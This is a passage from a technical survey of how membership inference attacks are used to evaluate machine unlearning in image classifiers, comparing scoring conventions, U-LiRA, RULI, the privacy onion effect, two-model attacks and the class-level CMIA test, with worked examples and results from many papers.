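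$TP$ stands for true positives and $TN$ for true negatives, and the names reflect a disagreement about which label is correct for a forgotten image. The forgotten images were in the original training set, so an attack that labels them as members is correct about how the original model was trained. But a successful unlearning method should make them look like images the model never trained on. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) takes this second view. It treats "training" as the positive class and "non-training" as the negative class, and counts every forgotten image labelled as non-training as a true negative.

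MIA efficacy is the more common choice among these papers. Fan and colleagues use it, as do Jia and colleagues and *Forget Vectors at Play* (2024), which tests both class and random deletion. Chen and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues use membership ASR, though Zhou and colleagues label it "MIA".

A higher MIA efficacy is not necessarily better when the retrained model's value is below 100%. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, removed aquarium fish from a CIFAR-100 network that predicts 20 broad classes, one of which is fish. Their method reached an efficacy of 0.99, which they took as evidence of effective removal. But a network can still learn the broad label from the retained kinds of fish. In a similar test in *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026), networks retrained without one CIFAR-100 subclass still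 classified about 24% of the deleted images correctly. An efficacy of 0.99 may therefore be higher than retraining would give. Cheng and colleagues say they want to reduce performance on the forget set as far as possible, not to imitate retraining. The score suits that goal, but it does not show that their model matches a retrained one.

Other papers report balanced accuracy or AUC, and guessing scores 50% on both. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that the attack labels correctly. An attack that labels everything as a member gets every member right and every non-member wrong, so it scores 50%. The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, and it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

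Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, use the AUC for random deletions. Their main attack compares the probability a model gives an image's true label with the average from four reference models that never trained on the forget set. For a deletion of 10% of CIFAR-10, the AUC was 59.5% for the original model and 50.2% for the retrained one. An AUC below 50% indicates overshooting, meaning that the forgotten images look less like training data than images the model has never seen. AMUN, a method that trains on images altered to fool the network, scored 44.2% after a 1% deletion, against 50.0% for retraining.

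When a paper doesn't define its score, you can usually infer the definition from the original model's result. That model was trained on the entire forget set, so most attacks label nearly all of those images as members.

| Score | Original model | Model retrained without the class |
|---|---|---|
| Membership ASR | Near 100% | Often near 0%, but depends on the attack |
| MIA efficacy | Near 0% | Often near 100%, but depends on the attack |
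| Balanced accuracy or AUC, on training and unseen images of the class | Above 50%, sometimes only just | About 50% |

Zhou and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 model scores 99.08, for example, so their "MIA" has to be membership ASR. If a paper doesn't report the original model's score, the retrained model's score is the next best clue to what "MIA" means, though a poor one for a random deletion.

### A worked example

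The following counts are invented. An evaluator has deleted the automobile class and applies the attack to its 5,000 training images.

| Model | Labelled as members | Membership ASR | MIA efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,900 | 98% | 2% |
| Unlearned | 600 | 12% | 88% |
| Retrained | 750 | 15% | 85% |

The attack success rate on the unlearned model is 86 points lower than on the original and three points lower than on the retrained model. As with accuracy, whether those three points matter depends on how much the rate varies between retrained models.

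The evaluator also applies the attack to the 1,000 test images of automobiles, which none of the models trained on. The attack labels 810 of them as members on the original model and 110 on the unlearned model, so the 86-point drop can't be read simply as the amount of memory the method removed.

The attack wrongly labelled 81% of the unseen cars as members before unlearning and 11% afterwards. These images were never in the training set, so the 70-point fall means that most of the 86-point drop has nothing to do with particular training images. The attack labelled nearly any car as a member at first because the original model recognised cars confidently. After unlearning, the model no longer recognises cars, so the attack labels nearly all of them as non-members.

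Balanced accuracy removes this shared part. For the original model, it is 58.5%, the average of 98% (training images labelled as members) and 19% (unseen images labelled as non-members). For the unlearned model, it is 50.5%, the average of 12% and 89%. The original model did treat its training images differently from other cars, but the difference in the share labelled as members was 17 points (98% minus 81%), not 98. After unlearning, the difference is one point, about the size of the sampling error with 1,000 unseen images.

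A retrained model's balanced accuracy should be close to 50% whatever its membership ASR, so this comparison has a known target even without retraining.

### How far the rate repeats forget accuracy

With equal groups of members and non-members, the correctness attack normally labels an image as a member if the model classifies it correctly and as a non-member otherwise. Its membership ASR on the forget set then equals the forget training accuracy, so reporting both is redundant.

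Attacks on confidence come close to the same thing, as Zhou and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 suggest.

| Model | Forget training accuracy (%) | Membership ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 99.08 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.12 | 0 |
| Random relabelling | 0.10 | 0 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| SalUn, without retained data | 9.98 | 11.70 |
| Gradient ascent | 11.12 | 7.44 |
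| Boundary Expanding | 11.32 | 0.86 |
| Fisher forgetting | 68.94 | 59.50 |

In 14 of the 16 models compared on this dataset, the share of deleted images that keep their old label is within five percentage points of the share that the attack labels as members. The larger exception is Boundary Expanding, whose network still gave 11.32% of the deleted images their old label, while the attack labelled only 0.86% as members. Its correct answers were probably not confident enough to look like training data, since the method spreads the network's response to the class over the remaining labels. Here the attack did add information, but about the network's confidence rather than its memory of individual images.

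Chen and colleagues' results for fine-tuning don't fit this pattern. Both groups fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network until it gave almost none of the deleted images their old label (0.22% in one case and 0.12% in the other). Chen and colleagues then found a high membership ASR, while Zhou and colleagues found zero. Differences in the networks and training settings may partly explain this, but a more direct explanation is that the attacks use different outputs. If a fine-tuned network confidently labels cars as trucks, an attack that uses overall confidence will still find members, while one that uses the probability of "automobile" will find none. The second kind of attack would also produce the exact zero for Zhou and colleagues' retrained model.

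Chen and colleagues rejected fine-tuning because of that high rate, but their attack may have detected either real traces of the deleted images or only a network that gives wrong answers with high confidence. Applying the same attack to unseen images of the deleted class would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. If it had labelled just as many of those images as members, the high rate would not have been evidence of memorisation.

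### Comparing seen and unseen images of one class

The accuracies published in these papers are enough for a rough version of that comparison with the correctness attack. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the class's training images and its error rate on the class's test images. For Chen and colleagues' networks, that gives 59.4% before unlearning and 51.5% after random relabelling, so by this measure most of the memorisation has gone.

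Zhou and colleagues used a more accurate network. Their original model correctly classified all the training images and 97% of the test images in the class, so the correctness attack had a balanced accuracy of 51.5% before any unlearning. When a network generalises this well, the attack can barely distinguish training images from test images. An attack on confidence might do better, but any attack of this design can only measure the loss of a difference that already existed between the model's outputs on the two sets.

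In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) ran into this limit with image generators. Their unlearning method adjusts a generator using directions in which learning the retained data interferes as little as possible with the forgotten data. They tested it using two designs of a loss-based attack, in which a low loss counts as evidence of membership.

In the same-class design, the members are training images of a class and the non-members are validation images of that class. The forgotten classes were the digit 1, male faces and golden retrievers. For the digit 1, the AUC was 0.484 on the original model and 0.480 after unlearning. For male faces, it was 0.502 and 0.503. In both cases, the attack performed at about chance on the original model, so these results cannot show that the method removed membership information. They support Mandal and Gottwald's more modest conclusion that unlearning did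 not make the leakage worse.

The golden retrievers seem to tell a different story. Mandal and Gottwald also report the attack advantage, which is the largest gap over all cut-offs between the share of members labelled as members and the share of non-members labelled as members. They convert it with

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1+\text{advantage}}{2}.$$

The advantage was 14% on the original model, which gives a balanced accuracy of 57%. But there were only 50 validation images of the class, and the 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.424 to 0.655, which includes 0.5, the value for random guessing. Choosing the best cut-off on the same few images also inflates the advantage, since some cut-off will look good by chance. An evaluator who uses this score should choose the cut-off on one half of the images and measure the advantage on the other.

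The cross-class design treats retained training images as members and images of the forgotten class as non-members. Mandal and Gottwald compared Labradors, a retained class, with golden retrievers, the class to be forgotten. Across the five unlearned models, the AUC was about 0.53 and the advantage about 6%, so the best attacker would be right about 53% of the time. The Class Membership Inference Attack (CMIA) also relies on the remaining class most similar to the forgotten one.

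Mandal and Gottwald take this as a sign of little privacy risk, but a score near 50% is ambiguous in this design. It means the model's loss on the golden retrievers was about as low as its loss on the Labradors it had trained on. A model that had forgotten nothing could give the same result, and Mandal and Gottwald give no cross-class score for the original model or a retrained one. A score far above 50% would also be hard to interpret, because some classes are harder than others. They left the digits and faces out of this test because those generators had clearly different losses on the two classes even before unlearning.

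The standard procedure for classifiers has the same weakness, because it learns to recognize members from nine classes and is then applied to a tenth. Running it on both an unlearned model and a retrained one can still show whether they treat cars the same way. The same-class comparison is a better test of whether the model still distinguishes its old training images from unseen ones, and the evaluator should run it on the original model first. If the attack scores close to 50% on the original, a similar score after unlearning is no evidence of success. Even after a clear fall to 50%, individual images can remain identifiable because the score is an average, so Vahedifar and colleagues used a per-example attack, U-LiRA.

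## When a membership score misstates forgetting

A membership attack that applies one rule to every image does badly when some images are much harder to classify than others. Suppose an engineer deletes 200 of the dog photographs in CIFAR-10 and keeps the rest, so the model still recognises dogs. For a deleted photograph of a typical dog, models retrained without it give a 96% probability of "dog", and unlearned models give 98%. For a deleted photograph of a dog half hidden by a blanket, retrained models give 20% and unlearned models give 60%. An attack with a single cut-off at 80% labels the typical dog a member on both kinds of model and the hidden dog a non-member on both, so it does no better than guessing. With a separate cut-off of 40% for the hidden dog, the attacker could usually tell whether a model had once trained on that photograph.

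*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes population attacks, which apply one rule to all images, from per-example attacks, which fit a separate rule to each image. The standard test on the forget set is a population attack. The paper's own U-LiRA is a per-example attack adapted from LiRA, a likelihood-ratio test for ordinary trained models.

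### How U-LiRA works

To test whether a model has forgotten one particular image, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Draw a training set that contains the image, train a shadow model on it, and run the unlearning method with the image in the forget set.
2. Train another shadow model on the same data without the image.
3. Record the probability $p$ that each of these two models gives the image's true label, and convert it to $\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
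4. Repeat with fresh training sets. Then fit one normal distribution, with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, to the values from the unlearned models, and another, with $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$, to the values from the models that never trained on the image.
5. Query the model under test, convert its probability to a value $o$ in the same way, and calculate

$$p_{\text{member}}=\frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal N(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}.$$

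Here $\mathcal N(o;\mu,\sigma^2)$ is the height of the fitted curve at $o$. If the result is above one half, the attack labels the image as a former training image. The conversion in step 3 maps values between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, which suits a normal distribution better.

For the half-hidden dog, the unlearned shadow models centre on a probability of 60%, or 0.41 after conversion, and the others centre on 20%, or −1.39. Suppose both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the model under test gives the photograph a 50% probability of being a dog, which converts to 0. The curve for the unlearned models is about 11 times as high as the other curve at 0, so $p_{\text{member}}$ is 92%.

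Step 1 of LiRA does not include unlearning. LiRA compares models that trained on the image with models that did not, so it detects signs of ordinary training. If unlearning has pushed the model's confidence in an image far below what retraining would give, LiRA tends to label that image as a non-member. U-LiRA will label it as a member, because its shadow models have gone through the same unlearning and show the same unnatural drop. U-LiRA can therefore detect the Streisand effect, which LiRA misses.

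The attack assumes an attacker who knows the training recipe and the unlearning method and has access to similar data. Few outsiders know that much, but an evaluator does. Hayes and colleagues argue that a privacy test should come as close as possible to the strongest conceivable attacker.

### What the stronger attack found

They trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images. They separately deleted 40 different random sets of 200 dog images from each classifier, producing 10,240 unlearned models for a single unlearning method. Half of those served as shadow models and half as targets. Each of the 5,000 dog images then had 128 shadow models that had trained on it and unlearned it, and 128 that had never trained on it. Unlike in step 2, the models that had never trained on the image had also unlearned other dog images.

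Before any unlearning, U-LiRA and the best population attack were each right more than 78% of the time. The two unlearning methods that did best were SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse, a method from Jia and colleagues that fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. Against both, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks close to successful unlearning. But U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's. If the population attack had scored exactly 55%, U-LiRA would have scored 60% to 65%.

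The population attack even had an advantage, since it learned from labelled outputs of the model it was attacking, while U-LiRA learned from other models. But the two attacks ranked the unlearning methods similarly, so the population attack, which needs less compute, may be good enough for choosing between methods.

The absolute figures probably overstate what would happen with a well-trained classifier. These networks were trained on only 25,000 images, without the usual random crops and flips, and reached 73% test accuracy. They overfit heavily, which makes membership attacks easier. The forget sets also contained 200 dogs rather than all of them.

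Averaging over images also hides how unevenly unlearning affects them. Hayes and colleagues compared each deleted dog image's membership probability before and after unlearning, averaged over 100 target models. The better methods lowered it for most images, but every method raised it for some. These methods aim for an average result. SCRUB, for example, stops when accuracy on the forget set is close to accuracy on unseen images of the same kind. At that point it may have removed too little information about some images and too much about others.

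A separate experiment on PaLM 2, a language model, showed unlearning going too far. Researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 ordinary prompts with answers and 300 planted ones, including 100 random strings, and then made it unlearn the strings. After two passes, the model's losses on the strings overlapped with those of models that had never seen them, and the U-LiRA attack became less accurate. From the third pass on, the losses were conspicuously high, and by the tenth the attack was as accurate as it had been before unlearning. Dropping each string from the process once its loss had risen far enough did not solve this, because the losses on dropped strings kept rising while the model unlearned the others. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

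Chance also affects the result for a single image. For one image of a dog, the researchers built 100 unlearned models that differed only in the random order of the training batches. U-LiRA identified the image as deleted on 90 of them and missed it on the other ten. An engineer who tests only one unlearned model may therefore see an image pass by luck.

### True positives at a low false-positive rate

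A per-example attack can still produce a misleading average. Suppose the attack is right half the time on 4,950 of 5,000 deleted images and 99% of the time on the other 50. Its average accuracy is 50.5%, which looks like guessing, but if each image shows a different person, 50 people have almost no protection.

Evaluators can expose such cases by reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of deleted images that the attack labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of never-trained images that it labels as members. The evaluator makes the attack stricter until the false-positive rate is, say, 0.1%, and then measures the true-positive rate. Guessing would also give a true-positive rate of 0.1%. In the example above, the attack would reach about 1.1%, eleven times the chance rate, because it finds nearly all of the 50 exposed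 people, who make up 1% of the set.

The measure also reflects how useful the answers are to an attacker. If an attack identifies 20% of the deleted images at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the two groups are equally large, about 95% of the images it flags are deleted ones. An attack that is right 60% of the time on every image has a similar overall accuracy, but only about 60% of the images it flags are deleted ones.

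An attack's AUC and its detection rate at a low false-positive rate can move in opposite directions. In one experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained small classifiers on features from a pretrained network, then deleted a random tenth of the data with NegGrad+, which runs gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set at once. The AUC of a U-LiRA-style attack fell from 0.554 to 0.523, closer to the retrained models' 0.501. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 2.3% of the deleted images, up from 1.1% before unlearning and compared with 0.1% on retrained models. NegGrad+ had made the deleted images harder to identify on average but the most exposed ones easier to identify with confidence.

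Measuring an attack at a very low false-positive rate requires many images that the model never trained on. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images of automobiles, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% amounts to one image, and the result depends on that single image. Pooling results over many target models, as both of these groups did, makes the estimate more stable.

### Choosing which images to attack

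A random forget set contains mostly images that an attacker could barely have identified even before unlearning. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that random samples therefore make unlearning methods look safer than they are. Their evaluation framework, RULI, first runs LiRA on ordinary trained models to find the most recognisable training images ("vulnerable") and the least recognisable ("protected"). It then builds a forget set from vulnerable and other images, and measures the attack only on the vulnerable ones.

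The table shows the true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 1%, so random guessing would score 1%. GA+ is gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retain set.

| Unlearning method | Random images from all classes (%) | Random images from one class (%) | Vulnerable images, deleted along with protected ones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| SCRUB | 3 | 1 | 8.5 |
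| GA+ | 7 | 3 | 22.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 4 | 4 | 18.5 |

Each figure comes from one run with at most a few hundred never-trained images, so 1% of them is only a handful and small differences mean little. The jump for GA+ is large enough to matter, and it does not show up in accuracy. On the mixed forget set, GA+ and SCRUB had nearly the same accuracy gap from retraining (7.75 and 7.5 points), but the attack caught more than twice as many vulnerable images after GA+.

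GA+ and SCRUB left vulnerable images more exposed in a mixed forget set than in a set of only vulnerable images, where the rates were 6% and 5%. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that the updates average over each batch, so the easy images weaken the updates that the hard ones need. NegGrad+ did not follow this pattern, and its rate for vulnerable images alone was 21%.

Most of RULI's extra power comes from the choice of images. The same group tested this on SCRUB over ten runs, using their own re-implementation of U-LiRA. On random images from one class, U-LiRA had a true-positive rate of 1.1% and RULI's attack had 1.7%. On vulnerable images, the rates were 8.6% for U-LiRA and 11.8% for RULI's attack.

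RULI also separates two easily confused comparisons. The privacy comparison sets models that trained on an image and then unlearned it against models that never trained on it but also went through unlearning. An attacker who has only the unlearned model faces this task. The efficacy comparison sets the same unlearned models against retrained ones to measure how closely unlearning imitates retraining. Against ℓ1-sparse, the attack's accuracy was 54.4% for privacy but 81.1% for efficacy. The method hid which images had been deleted, but its models still behaved quite differently on those images than retrained models did.

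ℓ1-sparse also reduced accuracy on some images that nobody had asked to delete, a loss that a membership score on the forget set cannot show. Retrained models correctly classified 96.2% of the vulnerable images that stayed in the training set. After ℓ1-sparse, that share was 45.1%, although accuracy on the whole retain set was still 94.8%.

Naderloui and colleagues left the deletion of a whole class out of their tests. They reason that an attacker can do well in that case without querying the model, presumably by guessing that any automobile was among the deleted data. This guess works only if the non-members come from other classes, because it can't distinguish deleted automobiles from unseen ones.

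An evaluator could adapt the design by training each shadow model on the retained classes and a random half of the automobile images, then unlearning all the automobile images that model trained on. Comparing the shadow models that had trained on a particular automobile image with those that had not would test for traces of that image. Comparing the unlearned models with models retrained without any automobiles would test whether they respond to the image in the same way.

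### Safe images that become exposed

Even a sound result for one image may not last, because it depends on the other training images. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran LiRA on all of them. For each of the 50,000 training images, they measured how often the attack correctly guessed whether a network had trained on it. They call this the image's attack success rate. Unlike membership ASR, it covers one image over many networks and counts correct guesses for both networks that trained on the image and networks that didn't. They then removed the 5,000 images with the highest rates, trained new networks on the other 45,000 and attacked again.

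At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack had originally caught 1.5% of all the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were to stay. The researchers expected it to catch the same 0.1% after the removal, but it caught 0.6%. Removing one layer of exposed images had exposed another, which is why the effect is named after an onion.

This probably happens because an image is unusual only relative to its neighbours. A strange photograph of a frog does not stand out much while the training set contains a few stranger ones like it, but it does once they are removed. The size of the deletion does not explain the effect, because removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, left the attack about as strong as before. Freed-up capacity in the network does not explain it either, since adding 5,000 mislabelled images from CIFAR-100 did not restore the protection.

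A few neighbours account for much of the change. For ten images that the removal had exposed, the attack's advantage over guessing rose from 0.42 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing only the 25 most influential images for each of them raised it by 0.22, more than half as much. For ten images that had been almost perfectly safe, a similar targeted removal raised the average advantage from 0.02 to 0.14.

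A service that handles deletion requests one after another therefore cannot rely on a single test of a deleted or retained record. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a hostile user could request the deletion of chosen records to expose someone else's. They did not test the removal of a whole class. If the same mechanism applies, deleting all the automobiles would do the most harm to odd-looking trucks that had automobiles as neighbours, so an evaluator could check those first.

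### When the attacker kept the old model

In all of these tests the attacker sees only one model, but a customer who saved the outputs of last month's version can compare them with the current version's. Min Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack for this situation in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. As Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, the attacker queries both versions about an image and trains a classifier on both sets of probabilities to separate deleted images from images that neither model trained on.

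The exact-deletion experiment of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which an attacker with both models could pick out the deleted records, shows why such an attack can work even when the deletion is perfect. For their linear models, the effect of a deletion has an exact formula. If $W$ and $W'$ are the weights before and after deleting the forget set $F$, then

$$W'-W=A'^{-1}\sum_{z\in F}\phi_z\left(\phi_z^\top W-t_z\right),$$

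where $\phi_z$ is the list of features of a deleted image, $t_z$ is its target output, and $A'$ is a matrix computed from the remaining data. The expression in brackets is the old model's error on the deleted image. The difference between the two models is therefore built from the features of the deleted images, and the model's error on those images tends to rise more than its error on others. An attacker with a list of candidates only has to look for the largest rises.

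Each of the 256 classifiers was trained on 2,500 images from a pool of 5,000. The attack compared the squared error on each image before and after the deletion, and the attack's success depended on how many images each deletion covered.

| Images deleted at once | AUC with both models | True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9998 | 96.3 |
| 10 | 0.9974 | 61.5 |
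| 50 | 0.987 | 27.8 |
| 250 | 0.953 | 10.7 |

With other feature extractors, and on CIFAR-100, the AUC for 250 deletions ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. In the setting shown in the table, a U-LiRA-style attack scored 0.813 on the old model alone and performed at chance on the new model alone, so the attacker learned far more from having both versions than from either one.

Members of larger batches are harder to detect, but the table is not a safe guide to a class of 5,000. After a class deletion, the model's error rises on every automobile, whether or not it trained on that photograph, so comparing the old and new models reveals less about individual images. But an attacker who kept the old model can always run an ordinary membership attack on it, and no change to the new model can prevent that.

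If an evaluator measured forgetting with a two-model attack, exact deletion would look like a failure. Results from Fu and colleagues show that it could even look worse than a crude approximation. Their attack, TC-UMIA, sorts images into deleted, retained and unseen, using the probability that the model gives the true label before and after deletion. That probability tends to start high and fall for deleted images, stay high for retained images and be lower both times for unseen images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on three datasets, including CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack's F1 score on deleted images, which combines the share of them that it finds with the share of its "deleted" labels that are correct.

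| Deletion method | CIFAR-100 (%) | CINIC-10 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 79.7 | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| Exact deletion by sharding | 85.5 | 63.7 | 96.5 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 76.7 | 59.5 | 90.2 |
| SCRUB | 70.7 | 49.3 | 85.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 67.8 | 51.9 | 78.3 |

A low score can mean that a model has forgotten less. Gradient ascent and SCRUB both score lower than full retraining on all three datasets. These approximate methods leave some deleted images with probabilities close to their original values, so the attack wrongly classifies those images as retained and the score falls.

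### What deletion reveals about retained data

Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who never asked for a deletion. In an experiment by Hayes and colleagues, U-LiRA assigned a higher membership probability to nearly 70% of the retained dog images after NegGrad+ than before, and to more than half after SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse. These methods continue to train on the retain set while they unlearn, so the model may fit those images more closely than before.

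Fu and colleagues report that attack success on retained images rose even after full retraining. ML-Leaks, a population attack, labelled 80.3% of retained CIFAR-10 images as members on the original model and 90.9% on the retrained one. On Tiny ImageNet the share rose from 72.3% to 83.4%. Other figures in the same paper put the shares after retraining at 92.9% and 86.4%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. TC-UMIA, which had access to both the original and retrained models, identified 96.1% of the retained images on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on Tiny ImageNet.

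The ML-Leaks increase warrants caution because the figures give the share of members that the attack identifies without a false-positive rate. An attack that labels more images of every kind as members would produce the same pattern. The increase also fits poorly with Carlini and colleagues' finding that, at matched false-positive rates, the attack was about as strong after retraining without 5,000 random images as it was before. More evidence at fixed false-positive rates would settle whether retraining itself exposes retained data in general or only the neighbours of unusual images.

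The case for an attacker with two models rests on a clearer mechanism. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, imagine a user who requests a deletion and then queries the model before and after, supposedly to check that the request went through. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, the attack calculates

$$\Delta(x,y)=\theta^u(x)_y-\theta^o(x)_y,$$

the probability of the true label under the unlearned model minus the probability under the original. When they deleted 5% of the training images from a CIFAR-10 network, predictions on retained images hardly moved, because the network had memorised them. Predictions on unseen images moved more, because the network had lost some of the examples it generalised from. A stable prediction is therefore a sign of membership. The attack fits one distribution of these changes for members and one for non-members, using shadow models,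 and labels each image by whichever fits better. Since it uses the same two distributions for all images, it needs much less computation than a per-example attack.

### Reading a failed attack and a successful one

When one attack fails, another might still succeed. U-LiRA, for example, can fail when the converted probabilities do not follow the normal distribution it assumes. Hayes and colleagues constructed an example in which unlearning splits an image's values into two clusters, one on each side of the values from models that never trained on it. The unlearned models' values have almost the same average and spread as those from the never-trained models, so the fitted curves nearly coincide and U-LiRA is right only about 58% of the time. Using a flexible curve that follows the actual shape of the data raises this to nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 image, the same change raised accuracy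 from 50.1% to 55.6%.

RULI uses such flexible curves by default, and an evaluator who has already trained the shadow models can try both with almost no extra computation. The best score from several attacks is only a lower bound on what the deletion leaks, however many attacks fail. A report that an attack failed should therefore name the attack, the images it targeted and the models the attacker could query.

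A successful attack has to be compared with the same attack on retrained models. When the attacker has only the new model, the target is chance, so a score clearly above chance counts against the unlearning method. A two-model attack has no fixed target. On Tiny ImageNet, its F1 score is 90.2% for ℓ1-sparse and 91.2% for full retraining, so the high score alone doesn't show that ℓ1-sparse failed to forget.

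Better unlearning cannot prevent that kind of leak, because it occurs even with perfect unlearning. The operator has to limit what the two versions disclose. When Fu and colleagues returned only labels from a small CIFAR-10 network, without probabilities, TC-UMIA's overall F1 score across the three groups fell from 62.9% to 53.3%. Training both versions with differential privacy, which adds noise to every update, lowered the score to 34.6%, about what guessing among three groups would give. It also reduced the network's test accuracy from 68% to 50%.

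## Testing the classes most like the forgotten one

Many membership attacks on a deleted class use the probability the model gives to the deleted label. A successful deletion of the car class pushes that probability close to zero for every photograph of a car, so it reveals little about how the model reached that state. The model's nine other outputs for these photographs can still differ a great deal depending on whether it never trained on cars or was made to forget them.

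### Where a missing class goes

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' models retrained without automobiles mostly labelled cars as trucks. They also retrained a model without each of the other CIFAR-10 classes in turn. Each model assigned most images of its missing class to a few similar classes. Some classes have one obvious alternative, while images of others, such as frogs, were spread over several. Other networks show the same pattern. In *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2023), a VGG11 retrained without cats, an older and simpler design than ResNet-18, labelled many cats as dogs.

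It is harder to guess which class a model will assign to the deleted images when nothing in the retained data looks much like them. *NOVO* (2025), which proposes a transformer image classifier designed for unlearning, deleted single classes from the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-20. The unlearned model classified aquatic mammals mostly as fish, but it classified people as invertebrates such as crabs and snails. A retrained model might give different results. Even when a similar class exists, the images may not be assigned to the one a person would expect. The retrained models of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues most often labelled CIFAR-100's beavers as shrews, although the dataset also contains otters. An evaluator therefore has to measure which class the deleted images are assigned to.

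### How CMIA works

The Class Membership Inference Attack (CMIA), from the same group, turns this observation into a test. It uses logits, the raw scores that the last layer gives each class before the network converts them to probabilities. For the automobile class, it works like this:

1. Retrain three models on the other nine classes, and record their logits on all the CIFAR-10 test images.
2. For each retrained model and each remaining class, train a two-way classifier on that class's logit alone. The truck classifier learns to separate the 1,000 test images of trucks from the 8,000 test images of the other eight remaining classes.
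3. Apply each classifier to the 1,000 test images of automobiles, and record the share it accepts as members of its own class.
4. Average the shares over the three retrained models. The remaining class with the highest average is the nearest neighbour, here "truck".
5. Train a new truck classifier on the unlearned model's own truck logits, and apply it to the same automobile images.
6. Compare the unlearned model's share with the retrained average.

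Let $T_f$ be the test images of the forgotten class, $z_j(x,r)$ the logit that retrained model $j$ gives class $r$ on image $x$, and $h_r^{(j)}$ the classifier from step 2, which outputs 1 when it accepts an image. The share in step 3 and the neighbour in step 4 are

$$\mathrm{Acc}_r^{(j)}=\frac{1}{|T_f|}\sum_{x\in T_f}\mathbf 1\!\left[h_r^{(j)}\big(z_j(x,r)\big)=1\right],\qquad r^*=\arg\max_r\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{Acc}_r^{(j)},$$

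where $n$ is the number of retrained models. If $\mathrm{Acc}_{r^*}^{u}$ is the same share for the unlearned model, with its own classifier, the result of the test is the gap

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{r^*}^{u}-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{Acc}_{r^*}^{(j)}.$$

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), which gives an earlier account of the attack under the name MIA-NN, suggests that the classifier can be a support vector machine. With a single logit as input, the classifier usually amounts to a cut-off fitted separately to each model.

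The paper calls the share "CMIA accuracy", which is easy to misread because high accuracy in most attacks means that the model leaks. Here the target is the retrained models' value, which is usually high, and most failing models score below it.

The share also differs from the proportion of cars whose top label is "truck". Suppose an unlearned model gives real trucks a truck logit of about 12 and other images about 0, and the cut-off is 6. If it gives cars a truck logit of 4 and lower logits for every other class, it labels every car as a truck, yet its CMIA score is zero. The score depends on whether the model responds to cars as strongly as it does to real trucks. Two classifiers can also accept the same image, so the shares for the nine remaining classes need not add up to 100%.

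### What the attacker needs

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe the attack as a game. A challenger flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a retrained model or an unlearned one, and also tells the attacker which class was deleted. The attacker wins by working out whether the model was ever trained on that class. In a face recogniser, winning would reveal that a particular person had once been enrolled.

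Every image in the test comes from outside the training set, so CMIA cannot show which photographs of cars the model trained on, as the membership claim requires. It tests only whether the model ever trained on the class.

In the main experiments, the attacker uses the retained training data to build the three retrained models. The scores varied little between them, and the authors conclude that one retrained model is enough. The test therefore takes much less compute than a per-example attack.

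In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the training data. The researchers split CIFAR-10's training images at random into two parts, trained the original model on one part, and let the attacker train a single retrained model on the other. The attacker also had the test images and the target model's output probabilities. The retrained model scored 83.1%, fine-tuning 66.8% and SalUn 2.1%. The 11 unlearning methods ranked nearly the same as in the main experiment, with only two adjacent pairs swapping places. An outsider with similar photographs could therefore run the attack, although the attacker's photographs in this test came from the same collection as the model's, which would rarely happen in practice.

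### Three attacks on the same methods

The same paper reports three membership tests on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The ordinary attack is scored by MIA efficacy, while the ideal U-LiRA score is 50%, the rate for guessing. SCAR trains the unlearned model to imitate the original on unrelated images. "Projection" is the method from *Deep Unlearning*, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues designed TREW to pass CMIA.

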